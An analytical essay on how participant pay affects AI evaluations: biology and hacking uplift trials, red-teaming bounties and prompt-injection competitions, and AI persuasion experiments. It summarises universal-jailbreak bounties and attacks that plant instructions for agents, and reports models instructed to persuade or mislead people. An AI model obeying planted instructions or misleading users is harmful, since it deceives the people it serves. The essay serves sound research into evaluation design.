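Active Site, a research nonprofit formerly named Panoplia Laboratories, ran the laboratory trial of 153 novices between June and August 2025. Participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, a total of 156 hours. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 81% were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

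The five tasks used harmless materials but covered skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals without instructions and could try each task as often as they liked. Staff gave no technical help, and the scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing human cells, where Active Site reports success rates of 69% with AI and 55% without, but this gap fell just short of statistical significance.

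After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would make success at a similar task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered people's chances somewhat or more than doubled them. The estimated probability of at least some benefit was 86%. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate than the group without AI on 21 of the 22 steps monitored.

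The researchers planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but there were so few successes that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Its main result is good evidence against the very large effect they had planned for, but weak evidence that AI made no difference.

### Whether the bonus rewarded attendance or success

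The published paper mentions hourly pay and a bonus "upon completion of the protocol", but does not give the amounts or define completion. The best available evidence suggests that participants earned the bonus by attending.

In May 2025, the recruitment company Mercor advertised the study as a 12-week job. *Chemistry Specialist*, a repost of that advertisement, offers $333.33 a week and a $1,000 "completion bonus", for a total of $5,000. At 20 hours a week, that is $16.67 an hour without the bonus and $20.83 with it. The advertised rate was $20 to $22, so Mercor seems to have counted the bonus as part of what an ordinary participant would earn. If the bonus had required success at the core tasks, only nine people would have received it.

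The researchers' definition of completing the trial supports the same reading, since participants had to either attend at least 35 sessions or succeed at all five tasks before the trial ended. Panoplia Laboratories used different wording in its early 2026 listing for a laboratory job, *Molecular Biology Technician*, which offers $30 an hour and a $1,000 bonus "contingent on successful completion of the tasks". This evidence is indirect, and because the novice trial ran for eight weeks instead of the advertised twelve, its other terms may have changed too.

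If the bonus stayed at $1,000 and rewarded attendance, its influence grew as the trial went on. At the start, it was worth $6.41 for each of the 156 hours ahead. A participant who left with ten sessions to go would have given up $25 for each remaining hour, on top of the wage.

The average participant attended 37 of the 39 sessions, and 128 of the 153 participants met the attendance requirement. Of the 25 who didn't, 13 were in the AI group and 12 were in the control group, which helped keep the comparison fair. METR's developers, by contrast, often refused or abandoned work they had to do without AI. Nobody knows how many of the laboratory participants would have stayed without the bonus.

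Ethics boards may limit completion bonuses. The University of West Georgia ethics board's *Guidance on Participant Incentive and Compensation* (2026) prohibits completion bonuses large enough to unduly influence people to stay when they would otherwise have left. But researchers offer these bonuses to reduce dropout. Paying $250 every two weeks instead of $1,000 at the end would reduce the conflict, because people who left would keep what they had already earned.

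### Effort and cheating in the laboratory

High attendance does not show that people worked hard. Participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but some hardly used the models. Heavier users were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable benefit. People who were having more trouble may also have used the models more.

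Both groups reported similar effort and frustration throughout the trial, so there is no sign that disappointed control participants stopped trying. But both groups were paid novices, so the comparison does not show how hard someone would work to carry out an attack.

Participants used devices the researchers supplied, and a firewall blocked AI tools for the control group. The researchers also told everyone not to study the tasks outside the sessions, but they could not enforce this rule at home. In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 control participants admitted using AI, each in no more than a quarter of sessions. Excluding these four did not change any conclusions.

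Even much more cheating would probably not have hidden a huge effect. The 95% interval for the difference on the main outcome ran from 9.9 percentage points in the control group's favour to 6.9 points in the AI group's favour. If a quarter of the control group had secretly used AI and benefited as much as the AI group, correcting for dilution, as in the previous section, would raise the upper limit to only 9.2 points.

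A large success bonus would have been affordable. METR puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million, and paying $10,000 to each of the nine people who completed the core tasks would have added $90,000, or about 5%. But if a control participant believed that AI would raise her chance of completing them from 6% to 12%, secretly using it would have raised her expected bonus by $600. She could have used it at home, where the researchers could not see her.

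That temptation would probably have grown during the trial. Between the second and eighth weeks, control participants became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while participants who had AI came to think it had helped them less. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Researchers who pay for success should therefore watch the control group especially closely towards the end, when participants may most overestimate how much AI would help them.

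The participants may also have been unusually conscientious. Mercor's advertisement asked for a grade average above 3.5 out of 4 and no academic disciplinary record. Such people might follow the rules even when cheating would earn them more. The same pay scheme could lead to more cheating in a less selective trial.

### Hourly staff in the Scale AI study

The AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio ran the study of 57 biology novices described earlier. Participants worked on difficult computer-based problems, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports as its main result that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as controls, but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5% for controls and just over 17% for novices with AI, which is about 3.4 times as high.

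Ten people without a scientific background did the written and multiple-choice tasks over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds, did coding tasks, usually one each. The study's platform recorded all use of the models it supplied, but it could not detect chatbots opened elsewhere.

The researchers cite participants' pay as a reason to trust the control results. Most people doing the written tasks were staff who worked in person for an hourly wage "without performance incentives", so they had little reason to cheat. The researchers used the same argument when some participants found benchmark questions posted online. They asked people not to look at the answers and trusted them to comply.

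This is a reasonable argument, but the same contract gave staff no financial reason to get a difficult answer right. Control participants' scores barely changed as they spent longer on a task, while the AI group's scores rose with time on most benchmarks. The control participants might have lacked the knowledge to make progress, in which case a bonus would have done little, or they might have stopped trying once they had a plausible answer.

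The odds ratio is very sensitive to whether a bonus helps one group more than the other. If a bonus had raised the control group's accuracy from 5% to 8% and left the AI group at 17%, the uplift would have fallen from 12 percentage points to 9, and the odds ratio from about 4 to 2.4.

A bonus might also have improved the AI group's results. On one molecular biology benchmark, novices with AI scored 25%, while the best model working alone scored 49%. Participants offered a bonus might have compared the models' answers more carefully or rejected fewer good ones. However, 83% of those with AI tried to verify the models' answers, so lack of effort does not fully explain the gap.

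The control group probably scored low mainly because they lacked knowledge. They averaged 5% on a virology test on which experts without AI averaged only 22%. Low effort could still have inflated the uplift, but it is unlikely to account for most of it.

The researchers' assurance about pay does not cover the 47 people who did coding tasks. The researchers thank "engineering volunteers" in the paper, who may have been among these 47. Volunteers have no bonus to gain by cheating, but they may care about their reputation or want to see how well they can do.

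### Hacking trials and trials with experts

The research organisation RAND ran a cybersecurity trial with 157 participants for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Participants attempted chains of hacking challenges. On the easiest chain, AI raised the success rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. RAND named motivation as one possible cause of the difference.

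Technically skilled participants may gain less from AI because they can already solve the challenge, or because they have better-paid work available and put less effort into the study, with or without AI. The first explanation would also apply to skilled attackers, but the second might not hold if the study paid better. RAND could distinguish the two explanations by offering some of these participants a bonus and checking whether their uplift changed.

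In June 2026, RAND retested the challenges with AI agents, which solved each one in under an hour. The agents used newer models, so their success does not show that the original participants underused the older ones. In future trials where participants can hand a whole challenge to an agent, low pay may mainly reduce the control group's performance, making the uplift look too large.

In an earlier trial, published in 2024, OpenAI gave 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students up to five hours to answer questions about creating a biological threat, and they used about three. On a 10-point scale, AI raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Participants could reasonably stop once they had answered every question, whereas an attacker would have reason to keep looking for mistakes. The answers are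 therefore a poor guide to the best that participants could have done with or without AI, though more effort might have helped those without AI as much as those with it.

A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory recruited ten of its own employees, none of whom had done this kind of bench work before. Employees may want to do well in front of colleagues, which could motivate them more than a modest fee. But a trial with ten people provides little information about the size of the uplift, whatever they earn.

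Some people think trials should focus on experts. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that experts will reach dangerous abilities with AI before novices do, and that future studies should use realistic attackers and scenarios. In a trial described in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates drew up plans for causing a biological catastrophe. Those with the model averaged 0.64, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, but no plan was fully workable.

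Experts paid a flat fee may give competent answers rather than their best ones. A bonus for quality could encourage more effort, but it also gives the control group a reason to consult a chatbot, which participants working at home can do with little risk of detection. Supervised sessions would make this cheating harder, but some busy experts would then decline to take part.

If every participant uses AI, researchers can pay for results without tempting a control group to use it against the rules. Active Site's *Molecular Biology Associate*, an advertisement for an autumn 2026 project, offers people with laboratory experience $30 an hour and a $2,000 "performance bonus" to work with tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. This design may show what motivated, experienced people can do with AI, but researchers would need a comparison group to measure uplift.

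### Whether paid novices overstate or understate the danger

An equipped laboratory gives paid novices an advantage over a real attacker. Active Site also presented the work as separate tasks, simplified some of them, and left out obtaining supplies and setting up a laboratory. A person working at home would face all the difficulties the study removed and might give up much sooner without a weekly payment.

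These advantages probably make success more common in both groups, but they may not increase the uplift. AI might be especially useful for planning purchases or combining separate steps, which the trial did not test. Or it might be useless for obtaining something an attack requires but suppliers will not sell to an amateur. In that case, AI could help with every laboratory task without increasing the number of successful attacks.

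A determined attacker has advantages too. He can spend months on the project, study at night, and switch to any new model and practise until he uses it well. He can also ask other people for help. Active Site blocked email and messaging, and let participants read online forums but not post. This may have made AI look more useful than it would be to someone with a knowledgeable friend, because the control group had nobody to ask.

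Extra time could shrink or widen the AI group's measured advantage. Half of the AI group had succeeded at growing cells by day 31, and half of the control group by day 45. A longer trial might have let the control group catch up on this task. On the harder tasks, which few people in either group completed, it might have let the AI group turn its lead on the early steps into more successes.

Researchers can pay participants to work longer more easily than they can give them a motive. At Mercor's advertised wage, another eight weeks would have cost about $2,670 per participant, or $408,000 for all 153. That is about a fifth of the trial's reported cost, and staff and supplies would add to it. A longer trial would at least show whether and how uplift changes as people gain experience.

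The success rates in Active Site's trial are probably higher than a lone amateur would achieve, because the laboratory removed so many obstacles. It is much less clear whether the trial overestimated or underestimated the uplift, so a risk assessment should not treat the 1.42 ratio as an upper or lower bound.

### Speed bonuses and human baselines

Researchers also pay people to do tasks so they can measure how difficult the tasks are for humans. METR uses these human baselines to calculate an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is measured by how long skilled people take. Participants' pay can therefore change the measured time horizon even when the model stays the same.

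Suppose skilled people take three hours to do a task when they receive only an hourly wage, but two hours when they can also earn a bonus for speed. A model that succeeds at tasks of this difficulty half the time has a time horizon of three hours by the first measure and two by the second. Hourly pay rewards slow work, so it can make a model look more capable than a speed bonus would.

If the bonus shortened every task by a third, each model's horizon would also fall by a third, but the estimated time for horizons to double would stay the same. If the bonus shortened long tasks by a larger fraction, perhaps because people take more breaks or check their work more often during them, newer models' horizons would shrink more than older ones' and progress would look slower.

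A speed bonus can also lead participants to rush and make mistakes. If researchers time only successful attempts, the average leaves out people who hurried and failed, and may mainly reflect the quickest and most skilled participants. Researchers should therefore report the failure rate beside the average time and pay the bonus only for correct work.

The right incentive depends on how people will use the baseline. An employer comparing AI with ordinary staff needs to know how long the job takes at ordinary pay, but someone asking whether AI can beat the best human effort needs a baseline from people with good reasons to work quickly and well. Time limits also matter. In the Scale AI study, novices with AI beat experts on three of four benchmarks, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

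### Choosing and reporting the terms

Active Site has continued to recruit novices, on more generous terms. Its advertisements for a *Humanities Research Fellow* in summer 2026 and a *Research Protocol Technician* in autumn both offer $26.25 an hour plus a bonus of $230 to $2,400. Active Site doesn't explain in either advertisement what determines the bonus. The autumn job pays $4,200 in wages for 160 hours of work, so the bonus could be from 5% to 36% of someone's total earnings. Such a wide range suggests that the bonus may depend on participants' results.

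According to both advertisements, participants will work either with AI or without it for the whole project, and may not use personal devices during work. The ban makes cheating harder in the laboratory, but it cannot stop participants from asking a chatbot for advice at home. If these rounds find more uplift than the 2025 trial, better models may be one cause, but stronger incentives and different participants could also contribute.

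In a supervised trial with novices, researchers could sensibly pay participants mostly by the hour, with small attendance payments every two weeks and the same modest milestone bonuses for both groups. They can use the formulas above to keep the reward for cheating below what a participant would expect to lose by it. In an unsupervised trial, where cheating is unlikely to be detected, leaving out bonuses for success is safer, though some people will make less effort.

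Readers can judge these choices only if researchers disclose them. Paskov and colleagues note that published uplift studies often omit important details of their methods. The teams they interviewed did not expect to publish 3 of the 16 studies, because of security or commercial concerns. These concerns rarely justify keeping pay secret, since an attacker learns nothing about biology or hacking from an hourly rate.

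Medical research offers a model for disclosing payment. SickKids (2026), a children's hospital in Toronto, asks researchers to report what kind of payment participants receive, what it is for, how the researchers chose it and when they pay it. In an uplift study, most of this would fit in a sentence or two, such as: "Both groups received $20 an hour and $250 for every two weeks of full attendance, whatever their results. We chose these payments to reduce dropout without rewarding secret AI use."

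## Paying people to find failures in AI models

Red-teaming usually needs no control group, so developers can pay for results without worrying about contaminating one. But the terms of payment affect which failures people look for, how long they keep looking and what it means if they find nothing.

### Four ways to pay a red-teamer

A tester paid by the hour can explore, keep careful notes and work through a dull list of topics without losing pay. But she earns the same whether the work is easy or hard, so she may keep trying things she already knows how to do.

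When developers pay testers for each failure, testers can profit by repeating one they have already found. At $20 per failure, a tester who produced a slightly different version of a known failure every minute could earn $1,200 an hour. If she looked for a new kind of failure instead, with a 10% chance of finding one each hour, she would expect to earn $2 an hour.

A single prize for the first success removes the reward for repetition, but it pays nothing to anyone who succeeds later. Testers therefore keep their methods secret and duplicate each other's work, and those who doubt they will be first may not start. A ranked competition can reward more people, but participants look for whichever points are easiest to earn.

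| Contract | What participants over-produce | What they neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | Routine attempts | Difficult failures that might take days to find |
| Payment per success | Variations on a known failure, and doubtful claims | New kinds of failure |
| Single prize for the first success | Duplicated work on one target | Partial failures, and targets that look out of reach |
| Ranked competition | Easy points against weak models | Serious failures that score no more than trivial ones |

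None of the programmes described below randomly assigned people to different contracts, so the table rests mainly on reasoning about incentives.

From 2019, the software project curl, whose data-transfer tool runs on billions of devices, paid more than $100,000 in bounties for 87 confirmed security flaws. Its founder describes the project's experience in a series of blog posts that includes *The pressure*. More than 15% of reports used to describe a real flaw, but the share fell below 5% in 2025 as people sent in convincing but false reports written by AI. These reports took almost no effort and might have earned a reward. The project stopped paying at the end of January 2026. Later that year, reports were arriving twice as fast as in 2025 and were much better, but AI tools had also improved, so the end of payment may not explain the change.

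### Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022

An early red-teaming project at Anthropic paid most participants per attempt, a contract that is not in the table. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes recruiting 324 people in the United States, 307 through Mechanical Turk and 17 through the freelance marketplace Upwork. The Mechanical Turk workers received $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations in which they tried to make a model behave badly, whether or not they succeeded. The Upwork freelancers received $20 an hour.

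Mechanical Turk workers could finish at least two sets of five an hour. Some submitted many attacks with little thought by reusing one sentence with different words filled in. Ganguli and colleagues attribute this to the platform's rewards for speed.

The project collected 38,961 attacks, about 80% of them from roughly 50 people. Unless those 50 were much less effective than the others, they also produced most of the successful attacks. Some workers were consistently better at drawing out harmful answers. The main comparisons between models held up when the researchers adjusted for these differences. But the range of failures found still depended heavily on what a few dozen people thought to try.

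Workers rated about 35% of their own attacks as successful. Other people who reviewed 1,000 of the conversations often disagreed about which attacks had worked. Even on a simple yes-or-no judgement, their agreement was only 0.49, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. These workers gained nothing by exaggerating, but if Anthropic had paid them for each self-reported success, they would have had a reason to count doubtful attacks as successful.

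The data set also had gaps. Nobody asked the models for malicious computer code, though their training data included code, and Anthropic's staff found successful kinds of attack that the crowdworkers missed. Pay may be one reason, but the instructions were also deliberately open-ended, and few workers may have had the expertise to think of such attacks.

### Competitions and bounties in 2025 and 2026

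Developers now rely more on public competitions, many of them run by the security company Gray Swan. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a month-long competition in which almost 2,000 people attacked AI agents built on 22 models. Participants won prizes for the number of successful attacks, for speed and for being the first to break a model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition to attack agents by planting instructions in material the agents read.

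Both competitions offered about $86 in prizes per entrant, but entrants did not contribute equally. Dziemian and colleagues note that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. One person supplied 63 nearly identical successes that covered 21 of the 41 scenarios.

Bounties usually set a harder target, a "universal jailbreak", which is a single method that makes a model answer every question on a list of forbidden questions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports two tests of filters meant to prevent this. In the first, nobody won the top reward of $15,000. The second was a week-long public demonstration of an updated system, and Anthropic announced prizes on the third day.

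| Programme | Entrants | Effort | Prizes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, March–April 2025 | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million attempts | $171,800 | 62,000 successes |
| Gray Swan, planted instructions | 464 | 272,000 attempts | $40,000 | 8,648 successes |
| Anthropic, two-month bounty | 183 | Over 3,000 hours | Up to $15,000 | No universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic, February 2025 demonstration | 339 | About 3,700 hours | $55,000 paid | Four entries answered all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak |

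All four successes came on the sixth and seventh days. If the demonstration had lasted five days, Anthropic would have reported that nobody succeeded. The prizes may have kept participants trying, or participants may have just needed more time. The demonstration also tested a different system from the earlier bounty, so the results do not show that the later prizes worked better.

OpenAI has run a series of bounties for universal jailbreaks on questions about biological risk. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten questions answered using several methods. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered the same prizes a few weeks later. In April 2026, the company offered $25,000 for a method that worked on five questions put to GPT-5.5, according to heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for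 biosafety*. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000.

These announcements set out the prizes and rules but not how many people took part in earlier rounds, how long they spent or whether anyone won. Participants also sign non-disclosure agreements, so if no success is reported, outsiders can't tell whether everyone failed or someone succeeded but isn't allowed to say so.

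Even a published count of entrants can overstate participation. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest in which 504 people registered but only 217 actively participated. About 98% of the active players solved the introductory task, and about 34% solved the last one.

### What a $25,000 prize is worth to a tester

A tester deciding whether to enter can estimate

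expected hourly pay = chance of winning × prize / hours of work.

Someone who sees a 2% chance of winning $25,000 after 200 hours of work can expect to earn $2.50 an hour on average (0.02 × $25,000 / 200). Doubling the prize raises this to $5. A specialist who normally earns $100 an hour would need an 80% chance of winning the $25,000 to match her usual rate. She may also have better bounties available. OpenAI pays up to $172,000 for exceptional discoveries of ordinary security flaws (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). With a 2% chance of winning after 200 hours, that payout would be worth $17.20 an hour.

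If only the first tester to succeed is paid, competition lowers expected pay further. Suppose 20 equally good testers each have a 20% chance of succeeding within 200 hours. A tester with no rivals would expect to earn $25 an hour. With all 20 competing, there is a 99% chance that at least one succeeds, so each has about a 5% chance of winning and expects about $6 an hour. A single prize is therefore least attractive when the safeguard is weakest, because many other testers are also likely to succeed.

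An attacker weighs his effort against the value he places on success, not against the prize. If 200 hours cost him $4,000 in lost wages, a 2% chance of success is worth taking as long as he values success at more than $200,000. A well-funded group or a fanatic might value it far more. An unclaimed $25,000 bounty is therefore weak evidence about what such attackers could do.

In ordinary software security, larger rewards seem to attract people who can find serious flaws. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, studied Google's decision in July 2024 to raise its top reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010. People found about 6 such flaws in the 18 months before the change and 20 in the 6 months after it. The response was much weaker for all kinds of flaw taken together, where a doubling of average payments corresponded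 to about 20% more discoveries.

The number of newcomers barely rose, but a few of them were very productive, and experienced researchers turned to more valuable targets. Google also launched a separate programme for its cloud services that October, which may explain some of the increase. If AI bounties work the same way, a higher prize may attract only a few more people, but those people could find the most serious failures.

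### How to read a null result

A null result means more when organisers know how many hours skilled people spent trying. Suppose such people need T hours on average to find a failure, and each hour offers the same chance. The chance that H hours of work produce nothing is

e^(−H/T).

The chance of finding nothing falls to 5% when the hours spent (H) are three times the average needed to find a failure (T). So if 3,000 skilled hours produce nothing, the average is probably more than 1,000 hours. The table shows what this implies for an equally skilled attacker who spends 200 hours.

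| Skilled hours without a success | Average time needed is probably above | Attacker's chance of success could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 hours | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 100 hours | 86% |
| 3,000 | 1,000 hours | 18% |

Participants in Anthropic's first bounty spent more than 3,000 hours in total, which would put it in the bottom row if all of them were skilled enough to succeed. If only a tenth of the hours came from such people, it belongs in the middle row, and the result offers little reassurance. Participants also averaged only about 16 hours each, so if an attack takes one person 100 hours of learning and refinement, all 183 could have stopped before finding it.

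Organisers can check testers' skill by first giving them an older system with a known weakness. If testers cannot find that weakness, their failure against a stronger system provides little information. Bozdemir and colleagues' contest worked somewhat like this. If its final task had been impossible, the failure of people who had solved the preceding tasks would have been more informative than the failure of all 504 registrants.

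A developer can also pay testers by the hour. At $100 an hour, 3,000 hours from proven testers would cost $300,000, whereas if nobody wins a $25,000 prize, the developer pays only to run the programme. The prize is cheaper partly because the developer may be getting very little work. A sensible compromise is to pay vetted people by the hour and add a bonus for each new kind of failure, but not for variations. This secures a known amount of effort and rewards people for trying unfamiliar approaches.

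### Why success rates are not misuse rates

A 3% success rate for paid attacks does not mean that 3% of ordinary uses go wrong. The rate also depends heavily on how organisers count. In Gray Swan's 2025 competition, about 3.4% of attempts succeeded (62,000 of 1.8 million), but *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives an overall rate of 12.7% because it divides by user sessions. In the competition on planted instructions, 3.2% of attempts succeeded, or 12.8% of the attacks that participants chose to submit for judging.

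The payment terms in a tester's contract also affect her success rate. Suppose she first succeeds on her 100th attempt. If she stops there, her success rate is 1%. If she is paid for each success and repeats the method successfully 100 more times, the rate rises to just over 50%, though the model has not changed.

A model can also have a serious weakness even when few attacks succeed. In the competition on planted instructions, only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios. For estimating an upper limit on the risk, the number of scenarios with a success matters more than the overall success rate.

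To estimate misuse, a developer also needs to know how often people attempt it. If one conversation in 10,000 is a harmful attempt and 3% of attempts succeed, there will be 3 successes per million conversations. A competition measures only the success rate, and only for paid people working under unusual conditions. Dziemian and colleagues' participants could read the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. A real attacker would often lack this information. Anthropic's demonstration graded answers automatically, whereas a real attacker might have to try dangerous instructions to find out whether they were right.

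### What misuse reports and real conversations add

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on people they have caught misusing their models, for example to commit fraud or spread propaganda. Nobody paid these people to misuse the models, so the reports show what some of them wanted and which methods they thought were worth the effort. Red-teamers may spend weeks on an unusual failure while criminals use the model for ordinary tasks, such as translating scam messages, that don't require getting past any safeguard.

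Misuse reports include only what developers notice and choose to publish. Suppose 900 clumsy and 100 skilled people misuse a model, and the developer catches 60% of the clumsy ones and 5% of the skilled ones. It will find 540 clumsy users and 5 skilled ones, so skilled users will make up less than 1% of known cases but 10% of all cases. Paid testers can show which methods the developer's monitoring misses.

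Collections of real conversations also include people who were never caught, along with the harmless use needed to calculate a rate. But they are a poor way to find rare events. If one conversation in a million contains a serious attempt at misuse, a random sample of a million has a 37% chance of containing none. When users decide whether to share their conversations, people with something to hide will usually refuse. Conversations also rarely show whether someone acted on the answer.

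Developers can't compare the rate of failures in paid testing with the rate in real use, but they can compare the kinds of failure. If a failure appears in misuse reports but no paid tester found it, the contract or instructions probably steered testers away from it. If testers found a failure that never appears in misuse reports, criminals may have no use for it or find it too difficult, or the developer's monitoring may miss it. The developer should check whether its monitoring would detect the failure before dismissing the finding.

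### The case for unpaid enthusiasts

Some people attack models without being offered money. *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, a 2023 study that interviewed such people, found that many did it out of curiosity or for fun, and that others were worried about the harm the technology might cause. Someone who enjoys the puzzle may continue long after a professional would have stopped because the expected pay was too low. Enthusiasts also choose their own targets, so they may find failures that no developer thought to offer payment for.

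Bounty hunters care about more than money. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (2023), people who look for software flaws ranked enjoyment highly, and one compared the uncertain payout to gambling. This helps explain why people enter a contest worth $2.50 an hour. Another said this hobby would stop being fun as a full-time job, so enthusiasts might become less useful to a developer that hires them as hourly staff.

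Enthusiasts test what interests them, so few will try the same safeguard in twelve languages or repeat last month's attacks after a minor update. They rarely record their hours, so when they report no failures, the result is even harder to interpret than it is with bounty hunters. Like other stand-ins for malicious actors, they also have different aims from real attackers. Someone who enjoys the puzzle may lose interest once a model gives a forbidden answer, whereas an attacker would then check whether the answer was correct.

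Enthusiasm may also be less likely to suffice as the work gets harder. The best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking chatbots, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). Attacking AI agents now takes more technical skill, and the company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says fewer people are both able and willing to do it. Gray Swan's online community still has about 15,000 people, but he says keeping them engaged has taken a lot of work. In October 2026 the company launched its largest competition so far, with $300,000 in prizes.

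## Measuring persuasion when the audience is paid to listen

In a persuasion trial, pay mainly buys attention. A political campaign has to find people willing to hear its message, but a researcher can pay people to listen. Trials differ in how much exposure they force. Some pay anyone who sends two messages, while others keep participants on the page for minutes at a time or tell them to concentrate. The more a trial demands, the less its participants resemble people who are free to close the window.

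### The largest trials

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults recruited through Prolific. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI model instructed to change their mind, and then rated it again. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

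On average, a conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with the control group. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

Participants received a fixed fee and had to complete only two turns of conversation to earn it, but they averaged seven turns and nine minutes, so some of the exposure was voluntary. Hackenburg and colleagues infer that people found the conversations engaging. However, the participants had already agreed to do a paid study and passed a short writing test to get in. Crowdworkers may also think a longer conversation makes researchers less likely to reject their work.

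Recruiting this many listeners took effort even though they were paid. Denison (2026), in *How a leading AI research organization ran one of the largest AI behavioral experiments*, describes how Prolific recruited for an unnamed client whose study matches this one in size. Over nine weeks, Prolific's staff admitted people from its waiting list, advertised the study, sent targeted messages and adjusted the study's description to attract more participants. They also reminded people to return for follow-up sessions. A campaign would have to attract a similar audience without paying it.

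In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested AI models before three national elections. Each model argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the American experiment, participants talked with a model for three rounds, or about eight minutes. The researchers told them beforehand that the AI was neutral and that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact. They revealed the AI's real instructions afterwards.

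American participants who talked to the pro-Harris AI were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Kamala Harris than those who talked to the pro-Trump AI. The equivalent gap was 8.4 points for Mark Carney in Canada and 9.5 for Rafał Trzaskowski in Poland. These figures compare two AIs arguing for opposing candidates, so they overstate what either did alone. Compared with their answers before the conversation, people who talked to the pro-Harris AI moved 2.1 points towards voting for her, and those who talked to the pro-Carney AI moved 5.0 points towards voting for him.

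To check whether careless answers had distorted the American results, Lin and colleagues removed the 65 participants, out of 2,306, who had failed an attention check. The gap in support for Harris barely changed, from 3.06 points to 3.09, and the gap for Donald Trump went from 2.22 to 2.14, so careless participants did not produce the effect. But removing them makes the sample even more attentive, and real voters include many people who would have failed the check.

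Lin and colleagues contacted the American participants again more than a month later, and 84% responded. They estimated how much of the effect lasted by checking whether the people who had moved furthest during the conversation were still furthest from their original answers. This needs fewer participants than comparing the pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups again, but random variation in the original answers can distort the result. Suppose a woman who would normally rate a candidate 60 happens to answer 50 before the conversation, then 60 immediately afterwards and 60 a month later. She seems to show a lasting change of 10 points, though the AI had no effect on her. If all the changes came from random variation like this, researchers using this method would still find that nearly half of each change had lasted, even after adjusting for people's original answers. With enough participants, comparing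 the randomised groups at the follow-up is safer.

### When the persuaders are paid too

In these trials, AI often competes against people who have little reason to try. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave both persuaders and listeners a reason to do well. In their main experiment, 888 people took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question. Some worked alone, and others chatted about each question with a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer to each question. The persuader and quiz taker each had to send at least two messages, and the quiz taker could not move on for two minutes.

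Everyone earned £5 for about half an hour's work. The 50 most persuasive of the 354 human persuaders also won £10 each, as did the 50 most accurate of the 708 quiz takers who had a persuader. A typical persuader therefore had a 14% chance of a bonus, worth £1.41 on average, and a typical quiz taker with a persuader had a 7% chance, worth 71p. The quiz takers who worked alone competed for 25 separate bonuses.

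Listeners chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% when it was a human. When that answer was wrong, they chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with a human. People working alone got 70% of questions right, while listeners got 55% right when Claude was misleading them and 62% when a human was.

Paying the human persuaders makes it less likely that Claude won only because they weren't trying. It doesn't rule this out, because people who doubted they would finish in the top 50 had little reason to make an effort. A bonus also couldn't make them fast typists, and they wrote an average of 14 words per question while Claude wrote 70. The experiment compares Claude with moderately motivated amateurs, and a professional fraudster or campaigner might do much better.

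The listeners' bonus helps limit demand effects, because a quiz taker who accepts a bad argument just to be agreeable reduces her chance of winning £10.

A follow-up experiment found a smaller advantage for the model DeepSeek v3. Overall, the model was not significantly more persuasive than the human persuaders in the main experiment, though it did better when arguing for wrong answers. This comparison is weaker than the one with Claude because the humans came from an earlier sample.

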